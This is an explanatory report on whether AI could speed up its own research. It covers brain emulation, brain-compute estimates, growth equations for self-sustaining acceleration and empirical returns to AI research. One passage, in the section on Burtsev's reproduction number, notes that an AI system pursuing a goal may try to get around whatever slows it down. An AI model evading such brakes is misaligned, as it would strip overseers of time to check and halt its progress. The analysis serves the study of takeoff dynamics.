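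Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, grew partly out of psychologists' experiments on animals. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed a method that learns from the difference between the reward it expects and the reward it gets. This method later helped to explain the brain when, in 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in much the same pattern.

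Other central methods owe little to neuroscience. Backpropagation, which trains almost all neural networks, uses calculus to work out how much each connection contributed to an error and then adjusts the connection. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and later studied the brain, objected in 1989 that real neurons have no obvious way to send such error signals backwards. The Transformer came out of research on machine translation in 2017. Its "attention" mechanism calculates weighted averages in a way that runs efficiently on parallel chips, though it shares a name with a human ability. Engineers learned the value of scaling by training models of different sizes and measuring the results.

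It is hard to say how much each borrowed idea mattered, since researchers might have found convolution without studying cats. But AI developers used simple findings that were already decades old when they became useful, and they didn't have to keep pace with current neuroscience. McCulloch and Pitts wrote in 1943, the work on cats is from around 1960, and the animal experiments are older than both.

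In 2023, Anthony Zador and a large group of co-authors, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, called for major investment in research that joins neuroscience and AI. Their paper, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Through NeuroAI*, proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match the skills of a real one, such as a beaver's ability to build a dam. The biggest advances of the next three years came from elsewhere. AI companies used reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers, and built agents that could use software tools for hours.

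Zador and colleagues could still be right that AI needs neuroscience to match the physical skills of animals such as beavers. Robots have long been worse than animals at controlling their bodies in unpredictable surroundings. But AI research happens mostly on computers, so lacking these skills would do little to slow AI's acceleration of its own research.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation means copying a brain into a computer closely enough that the copy works for the same reasons as the original. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

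To build a computer model of a brain, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They then kill the animal, cut its brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one image to the next. The result is a wiring map, or connectome. Finally, they write a program in which equations represent neurons, link the equations according to the map, and adjust them until the program's activity matches the recordings.

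The table shows how far the mapping and recording had come, mostly according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for several individuals | About half |
| Fruit fly | 166,700, including the nerve cord | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
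| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Small samples from patients |

Mapping has advanced fastest. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In September 2026, the HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and their partners released a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, 2026). The map took ten years and 44 person-years of checking by hand, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026).

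Larger brains are much harder to map. Schons reports that checking a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At that rate, checking all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million person-years. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, cuts human checking about 80-fold, which would leave roughly 17,500 person-years. Schons thinks that with this tool and new ways of enlarging and labelling tissue, a full mouse map could take about five years and cost $100 million.

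Recording neural activity is further behind than mapping. No team has recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The fastest optical methods collect about 20 million measurements per second, while Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion, or 700 times as many. Recording also has to happen in a living animal, whereas mapping can be done slowly on dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future.

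Without such recordings, simulations involve a lot of guesswork. Schons describes how researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI models. They had to infer the wiring from a brain scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. Dueweke (2025) reported for the Allen Institute that another team used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections.

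Fly simulations are more faithful because they use a map of a real brain. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into a model of the whole fly brain, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Most of the simulated brain had to stay silent to avoid interfering. In March 2026, a company called Eon Systems connected a similar model to a simulated body that could walk and groom itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), this model can't form memories because it has no rules for how experience changes its connections.

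When the male fly map came out, hobbyists used it to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of the demonstrations Mineault could find code for, the fly's senses didn't really guide its movements. For instance, the fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on one song and couldn't play others.

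Researchers already have enough computing power to emulate a fly. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a hobbyist's project that ran all 166,700 neurons faster than real time on a single consumer graphics card. But researchers lack data about how individual neurons behave and how they change as the animal learns. An emulation that couldn't learn would be useless as an AI researcher, because it could never remember the result of an experiment.

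Schons thinks a convincing emulation of a small animal such as a fly is possible within three to eight years. If that succeeds, Schons's optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but it could come 20 to 50 years later. It would probably be a generic brain without any particular person's memories. These dates are very uncertain, but they make it unlikely that anyone will emulate a person before AI developers find out whether the third route can reach human level.

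### Learning from less data

Brains still learn language from far less data than current AI systems do. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person who read or heard 30,000 words a day would need about a million years to get through that much text, yet children speak fluently within a few years. People also keep learning from their work each day, which AI models trained in the standard way can't yet do.

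In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that language models won't lead to superintelligence but that another kind of AI, which learns more like the brain, will. In the earlier series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, meaning that these parts have a powerful learning method at birth but almost no useful knowledge. A smaller part, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies innate drives such as hunger and curiosity.

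People often explain children's quick learning by saying that evolution did much of the training in advance. The human genome holds less than 800 megabytes, which is too little to store much detailed knowledge of the world, so much of what evolution passed on must be a good way to learn, together with some well-chosen starting points.

It is less certain that the learning method is simple. One old idea is that the cortex repeats the same basic circuit everywhere and that its regions differ mainly in what they are connected to. A lecture in CBMM's *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* attributes this partly to the neuroscientist Otto Creutzfeldt. If the idea is right, a single algorithm might explain a great deal, but there may be no such algorithm if the regions work in many different ways.

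The comparison with children is also imperfect. A child sees, touches and moves things as well as hearing words, and no child learns as many languages or facts as a language model does. Still, children learn from so many fewer words that they probably have a better way of learning.

Even if AI needs such an algorithm, its developers may not need neuroscience to find it. They can define the goal as learning more from less data, without referring to the brain, and they can test candidates entirely on a computer. BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best language model they can on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child takes in by the early teens. AI researchers could try thousands of methods on a problem like this. Byrnes himself thinks the learning method is much simpler than everything a brain learns with it, which would make the method easier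 to find. Researchers could also code and test proposals from the existing neuroscience literature.

If AI progress did depend on new findings about the brain, AI could speed up some of the work. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and human checking $7–21 billion. AI could remove most of the checking cost, which made up more than 95% of the total. But the plan also required 20 electron microscopes to run for about five years, and better software alone wouldn't make them finish sooner. Schons doubts that AI will speed up brain emulation as much as other work, because much of the process involves handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast that can be done.

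The case that AI progress depends on understanding the brain is therefore narrower than it was in 2011. AI research would have to wait for neuroscience only if the missing algorithm is essential, no amount of searching on computers can find it or a substitute, and the clue lies in a measurement that nobody has made, perhaps of how individual connections change over days in a learning animal. This is possible, but AI has never had to wait for a new finding about the brain, and the speed of AI progress since 2011 makes it even less likely.

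### The brain as a yardstick

Forecasters also use the brain to judge how much computing power is enough, which doesn't require knowing how the brain works. If the brain's activity amounts to a certain number of operations per second, a computer that fast should be able to match it with the right software.

The simplest estimate counts signals. The brain has about 10^14 connections, and each carries on the order of one signal per second. If a computer needs about ten operations to reproduce the effect of one signal, then

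10^14 connections × 1 signal per second × 10 operations = 10^15 operations per second.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the research funder Open Philanthropy, compares several ways to estimate the answer. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, and considered figures from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. One high-end AI chip from 2022 can perform about 10^15 simple operations per second.

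Schons estimates that even a basic emulation of a human brain would need about 10^19 operations per second and 20,000 GPUs, because it has to reproduce what every neuron does from moment to moment. That rate is about 10,000 times the yardstick, which only covers matching the brain's performance. This gap is another reason to expect a system built from scratch to come first.

A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 in 30 years (about 10^9 seconds), while its owner grows up and learns a profession. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times as many, 2 × 10^25, to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. GPT-4 was still far less capable than a trained researcher.

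Either the estimate for the brain is too low or the brain learns more from each operation. If the second is right, much better learning software is possible on the chips that companies already own, and the software feedback loop could continue much further. But a brain also benefits from the evolution that shaped it. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated that all of that evolution took around 10^41 operations, 10^17 times as many as one lifetime. The brain shows that efficient learning is physically possible, but AI researchers can't use the brain estimate to work out how much searching they would have to do to find a way to achieve it.

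## The mathematical condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Better AI speeds up progress by doing more of the research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Progress accelerates on its own if the first effect outweighs the second. Cunningham and colleagues use a short model to show exactly when that happens, building it in steps from an equation that economists had used for other technologies.

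### Jones's equation for discovery

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 as a model of technological progress in general. Applied to AI research, and without a constant that only sets the units, it is

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate of discovery (how fast A rises), and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The earlier estimate of what a laboratory could do with 1,000 times as much labour used a λ of 0.5.

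The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder. If β were 0, a fixed group of researchers would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β were 1, they would add the same absolute amount every year, which would be a shrinking percentage of the total. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, β has been well above 0, so steady growth has required more and more research.

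With β at 0.6 and a fixed group of researchers, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 18 and the third almost 28. To keep doubling its efficiency every year, a laboratory would have to enlarge its research staff by about half each year, even if no work were duplicated. Jones thought that population growth had sustained technological progress in much the same way. Toby Ord of Oxford University explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that better technology supported a larger population, which produced more technology.

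### Adding AI to the equation

In Jones's equation, a rise in A doesn't increase the number of researchers. Aghion, Jones and Jones removed this restriction in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), before the current debate about self-improving AI. They let machines take over the tasks that produce new ideas and found that discoveries could then speed up further discovery.

Cunningham and colleagues do it by letting AI capability, C, contribute to research alongside a fixed number of people. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, which also stays fixed. They leave the exact form of these relationships open, but the reasoning is easiest to follow with two constant elasticities, p and q:

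dA/dt = L^λ · C^p · A^(1−β)

C = A^q

If AI becomes 1% more capable, discovery speeds up by p%. If algorithms become 1% more efficient, capability rises by q%. Putting the second equation into the first gives

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β+pq)

A 1% rise in efficiency now affects discovery in two ways. Directly, it changes the rate of discovery by (1−β)%. It also makes AI q% more capable, which speeds up discovery by a further pq%. The total elasticity of discovery to algorithmic efficiency is the sum of the two:

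total elasticity = (1 − β) + pq

Efficiency grows at a percentage rate equal to dA/dt divided by A. When A rises by 1%, the bottom of this fraction rises by 1% and the top rises by a percentage equal to the total elasticity. The growth rate therefore increases only if

(1 − β) + pq > 1

which is the same as pq > β. The loop through capability has to more than make up for the growing difficulty of research.

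The number of researchers doesn't appear in this condition. Hiring more people shortens every doubling by the same proportion, so it makes progress faster without making it accelerate. A shortage of people, chips or data can still matter, because AI may then contribute less and less, which would lower p or q. If better AI also brought in money for more chips, that additional loop would strengthen the feedback.

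The scale for measuring capability doesn't affect the condition either. If researchers replaced C with its square, q would double and p would halve, so pq would stay the same. They still need some scale to estimate p and q from data. The condition concerns algorithmic efficiency, so capability could level off while efficiency continued to accelerate.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research and never gets smarter, but needs less and less compute to run. Doubling its efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips. This makes pq equal to λ, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. The imaginary company from the start fits this case, with a λ of 1. Its progress slowed when each doubling took three times as much research as the last (β of about 1.6) and accelerated when each took one and a half times as much (β of about 0.6). Ord calls the accelerating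 version a "labour explosion", since only the quantity of AI labour grows. He considers it something of a lower bound because real AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Three regimes

Suppose β is 0.6, so the direct effect is 0.4, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If pq is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, the total elasticity is 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2, respectively.

If the exponent is 0.8, doubling efficiency makes discovery 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast. But the next doubling has to add twice as much efficiency as the last, so it takes 2 ÷ 1.74, or about 1.15, times as long. If the exponent is 1.0, discovery becomes exactly twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. If it is 1.2, discovery becomes about 2.3 times as fast, and each doubling takes only about 0.87 times as long as the one before.

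| Total elasticity | Each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |
| 1.0 | Equally long | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings make algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient. Without any help from AI, the total elasticity would be 0.4, and the ten doublings would take about 122 years if the first one still took a year. So feedback that is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration can still shorten the time needed by about a century.

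*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had described similar regimes without equations like these. Which regime applies depends on how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting its gains in itself. Low returns would lead to an "intelligence fizzle", moderate returns to steady exponential growth like that of the world economy, and high returns to an explosion. Yudkowsky asked other researchers to turn their positions on these returns into explicit curves that evidence could contradict.

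Evidence can easily be too rough to distinguish the regimes. Ten doublings take 128 months if the total elasticity is 0.98 and 113 months if it is 1.02. The first path slows down forever while the second speeds up, but an observer would need about a decade of very accurate data to tell them apart. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback has so far been below the threshold but is getting stronger.

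### Infinitely many doublings in 93 months

At a total elasticity of 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that their lengths add up to a finite time:

12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 93 months

(The exact ratio is 2^−0.2.) Infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years, so efficiency grows beyond any limit within that time. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type II" growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate also rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date.

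No real system could follow the equation all the way. Algorithms can't become infinitely efficient, and progress might stop well short of the physical limits because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data. The doublings would also become too fast to carry out. After about 85 months, efficiency would be 260,000 times its starting level, and the next doubling would have to take less than a month. Eventually, a company would have to design, train and test a new generation of AI in a day, and later in a second.

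Ord works out how fast the time per generation would have to shrink for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Halving it each time would be enough, as in the earlier example of AI systems that design their own processors. But if generations took 12 months, then 6, 4 and 3, with the nth taking 12/n months, the total time would grow without limit, so only finitely many generations would be complete by any given date. Such a sequence could still produce enormous improvements, but not infinite capability at a finite date.

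Ord considers a different path plausible. Progress would begin at a steady exponential pace set by human researchers. It would speed up as AI shortened each generation, then settle into a much faster exponential once the generations could get no shorter, and finally level off. The equation with an elasticity of 1.2 might describe the period of acceleration well even though it fails later. A one-off speedup could also be dramatic without continuing acceleration. If AI made research permanently ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

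Growth can also accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any date. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the total elasticity would approach 1 but always stay above it. A measured elasticity above 1 therefore shows that growth is accelerating now, but is only weak evidence about where the acceleration ends.

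### Growth spurts

Real elasticities needn't stay constant. One reason they fall is that AI may improve one part of the work much faster than another. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that are both necessary for training a model. Overall efficiency, A, depends on the efficiency of each:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

The formula adds up the compute each process needs, and a process that is twice as efficient needs half as much. Suppose the first process needs 10 units of compute and the second needs 90, and AI can improve only the second. Doubling A₂ cuts the total from 100 units to 55, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. The next doubling cuts it to 32.5, a further gain of 1.7 times. By the fifth doubling the gain is only about 1.2 times, and the total can never fall below the 10 units that the first process needs.

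The elasticity of A to A₂ equals the second process's share of the compute. This share starts at 0.9 and falls towards zero, weakening the feedback loop, so the spurt can end early. If the second process improved according to the elasticities in the 1.2 example, growth in overall efficiency would stop speeding up once its compute use had fallen from 90 units to 80. Efficiency would keep rising, but its growth could accelerate again only if AI began to help with the first process too.

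A process can also reach its own limit, like the low-level code that can at most double in efficiency. AI might advance in a series of spurts, as researchers automate the work on one part, use up the possible gains and move on to another.

A similar problem arises when AI can do some research tasks but not others. Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many complementary tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. When σ is below 1, a shortage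 of work on a few tasks slows research as a whole.

If AI can do 90% of the tasks, people have to do the other 10%, and σ is 0.5, then with unlimited AI labour the automated tasks would take no time, which would make research ten times as fast. Moving the people who used to do those tasks to the remaining ones would make it ten times as fast again, so the most the company could gain is a hundredfold speedup. Raising this limit requires AI that can do more kinds of task, not just more efficient AI. But extending AI to more tasks isn't enough on its own, because the same chips then have to cover more work.

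Tadepalli finds that lasting acceleration has two requirements:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

In this version, A is the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, AI produces η% more research per unit of compute, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. With λ at 1, β at 0.6 and σ at 0.5, acceleration sustains itself only if each doubling of A raises AI's research output per unit of compute by more than 52% and cuts the human share of tasks by more than 19%. Exceeding one requirement can't make up for missing the other, although progress may accelerate for a while before the unmet requirement limits it.

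Aghion and colleagues had shown that if tasks are complements and AI can do only a fixed fraction of them, scarce human labour prevents growth from exploding. Tadepalli's model covers a case missing from the earlier economic work, in which AI never takes over every task but the human share keeps shrinking. Acceleration can then last as long as that share shrinks fast enough.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

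Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will grow by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χa / h

The gain a is how much an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if laboratories could use everything it contributed. The fraction χ is the part of this gain that remains after testing, training and deployment and reaches the next generation of AI. The hardening rate h is how quickly research gets more difficult as capability rises. If R is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in each later generation, while if R is below 1, its effects fade.

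Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale of how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks. If this capability is the logarithm of A, then h is Jones's β and χa is the loop pq. Without delays, R > 1 is then the same condition as Cunningham and colleagues' pq > β. Burtsev's version shows more clearly that passing the threshold depends on the rest of the laboratory as well as its AI. If a is 1 and h is 0.6, a laboratory that uses half of what its AI contributes has an R of 0.83. If it tests and adopts 80% instead, R rises to 1.33 with the same AI.

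The hardening rate can change too. In Burtsev's main example, research gets harder without limit as an approach to AI nears its ceiling, and h doubles each time the remaining distance halves, so R must eventually fall below 1. A new architecture could raise the ceiling and start another period of self-amplification.

Rapid progress doesn't show that R is above 1. A laboratory with a total elasticity of 0.8 could have so many researchers and chips that its first doubling of efficiency takes only 1.2 months, while a laboratory with an elasticity of 1.2 needs 12. In the first year, the first laboratory doubles its efficiency six times and the second does so once. The first stays ahead for about seven years, even though its progress is slowing and its rival's is speeding up. Self-amplification can also begin without a visible jump, because just above the threshold each improvement leads to one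 only slightly larger. To detect it, researchers would have to measure how much each gain in AI adds to later research and how fast that research gets harder, since a steep line on a benchmark chart shows neither.

Development time limits how fast self-amplification can go. Let τ be the time before an improvement in AI comes back as more productive research. However many researchers and chips a laboratory adds, the effect of an extra improvement can't grow faster than the continuous rate

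ln R / τ

which means by a factor of R in each period of τ. With an R of 1.33 and a delay of six months, an improvement that puts a laboratory 1% ahead of where it would have been could put it at most about 1.8% ahead a year later. If the delay were one month, the limit would be about 32%. More compute could still help indirectly, by shortening the delay.

Yudkowsky described a physical case in which delay mattered greatly. In the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them, so its rate took two minutes to double. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the late ones, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. The slower growth let the physicist Enrico Fermi run the reaction for 28 minutes and then shut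 it down. Yudkowsky didn't offer this as proof of anything about AI. He noted that an AI developer, or an AI system pursuing a goal, may well try to get around whatever is slowing it down, which uranium doesn't do.

Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none could alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, so an improvement confined to either one would fade. Each also learns from the other, which adds 0.4. If both improve by 1%, each laboratory's next generation gains 0.7% from its own work and 0.4% from the other's, or 1.1% in total, so the improvements grow. For larger networks, Burtsev puts these numbers into a matrix and uses its largest eigenvalue in place of R.

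Burtsev simulated three such networks to see how much sharing might matter. In the open network, improvements spread easily, and AI went from a human-level mark to a superhuman one in 2.8 years, even though research effort was 20% below a reference level and every participant started below the threshold. Closed laboratories that shared little took 6.1 years, despite more effort and shorter development cycles. Rival international blocs, with effort 20% above the reference level but longer cycles, took about 4.5 years.

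Burtsev chose these values for illustration, so the years aren't forecasts. Adding up the gains also assumes that the laboratories find different improvements. If rivals tend to discover the same improvements at about the same time, each gains little from seeing the other's work, and the industry may be no closer to the threshold than its leading laboratory.

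## Whether AI software improves faster than it gets harder to improve

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, but people have done it for decades, and the record of their work gives some idea of how quickly it gets harder. The usual measure is the return to research, r:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Suppose a program's efficiency doubles every year while the effort to improve it doubles every two years. Each doubling of effort then brings two doublings of efficiency, so r is 2. If effort had to double every six months for the same progress, r would be 0.5. As long as both grow steadily, r equals λ/β in Jones's equation. In the simplest case, where AI does all the research and improves only by needing less compute to run, progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1.

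### Crops, chips and software

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured how fast research was getting harder in several industries. It counted research effort as R&D spending divided by the earnings of skilled workers, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. In the United States as a whole, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold. In the chip industry, growth per researcher fell by 6.8% a year while chip density grew by about 35% a year, which makes β about 0.2 and r about 5.

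So ideas can get harder to find even in a field whose return is far above 1. Thorstad's evidence that research gets harder is sound, but it doesn't show whether a feedback loop would fade.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applied Jones's equation to software. For chess, it tracked how much less computing the open-source program Stockfish needed to play equally well. The table combines the paper's results with three from Bloom and colleagues (corn, the US economy and chips) and gives 90% intervals where available.

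| Field | Return to research (r) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Corn yields | 0.1–0.2 | |
| US economy | 0.3 | |
| Chess software | 0.8 | |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Chip density | 5 | |

Software has done better than crops, but only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. The intervals leave out some of the uncertainty, because it isn't clear whose effort to count. For chess, it could be the people who work on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. A small new group usually grows faster than a large old one, so counting only the small group gives a lower r. Some of the progress may also be due to computing power, which increased every year. Erdil and colleagues report that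 often no measure of effort explained progress much better than assuming that effort made no difference.

Whether an r above 1 leads to accelerating progress also depends on what is doubling. Denser chips didn't produce more chip researchers, so chip progress didn't explode despite an r of 5. AI that is cheaper to run does supply more AI researchers, but the most relevant estimate here, the one for image recognition, measures the cost of training a system rather than running it.

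Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from that estimate in Forethought's March 2025 analysis. They thought 1.4 left out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and prompts, and much of the value of new abilities. Including each of these might double r, so they guessed that the true figure was between 1 and 4. All the data came from years when computing power was growing, but they wanted to know what would happen if that growth stopped. For that case they lowered the range to 0.5–2, which extends well to either side of the threshold.

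Even a value of r near the lower end would allow fast progress for a while. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling of software took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in ten months.

### A simulation with fixed compute

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned these estimates into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips after that, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety. Three numbers largely determine what happens next.

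One is the initial speed-up. Research labour rises 900-fold, but Davidson and Houlden expected software progress to become only about eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. Survey answers from five AI researchers implied a speed-up of about ten, and other methods gave 15 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

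Another is r, for which they used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. They reached the median by adjusting the image-recognition estimate five times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for methods that work only on more hardware | 1.7 |
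| Returns fall as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is only slightly above 1, and it depends on large adjustments. One of them doubles the estimate from 1.4 to 2.8. The factor of 2 is a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead of 2, with no other change, would make the final figure about 1.0.

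The remaining number is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assumed that the first AI able to do all the research would take 10^28 operations to train, 10,000 times their estimate for a human lifetime of learning. They then listed ways to learn more efficiently than people do. For example, an AI system could spend all its time on relevant material, and its learning method wouldn't be limited by the size of a skull. In total, they allowed for efficiency gains of 6 to 16 factors of ten. They described much of this as guesswork.

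They ran the simulation many times with numbers drawn from these ranges, and put the chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20%. For progress within four months, the chances were about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent rate, from software and compute together. They attributed half of that progress to software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

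Most of this speed comes from the initial jump in pace rather than from further acceleration. If software progress became eight times as fast and then stayed at that pace, one year would bring eight years of software improvements, or four years of overall progress. At the median settings, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limits. So the 60% figure mainly reflects the effect of suddenly giving a company 900 times as much research labour. To fit ten years of progress into one, progress would usually have to keep accelerating for longer.

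Davidson and Houlden got broadly the same result when they assumed that AI took over the research gradually or that the company had to train each new model from scratch. However, Forethought notes that Ege Erdil, who led the 2024 study of software returns, and Matthew Barnett doubted that such an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

### How much research one ECI point must add

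The simulation starts once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether the feedback was already strong enough in 2026, when people still did much of it. They wrote the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They took the last term from Epoch AI's data, in which a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assumed that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency would raise the score by the same amount. The middle term then has to be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

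Gaining one ECI point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort if the return is 1. A model that scores one point higher can make up for the growing difficulty of the next step if it adds at least that much effort by itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive to make up for that difficulty.

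To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in the document that accompanied another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is

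ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise nearly 12-fold.

The threshold is uncertain because the estimate that efficiency triples each year is from 2024 and covers only pretraining, the longest stage of a model's training. A 2026 estimate for all AI software is tenfold a year. If effort still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that compute as effort would lower the return and raise the threshold again. Most of these estimates also come from years when companies were training increasingly large models, and some efficiency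 gains may depend on that growth.

The 9% average is more likely to be too high than too low. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably an overestimate. A survey of 349 technical workers by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point. Labour is also only part of research effort. If salaries make up a third of the cost and compute the rest, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

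Recent gains per point can also be larger than the average. If the first 10 of the 16 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times, the early points would have added 4% each and the late ones 16%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

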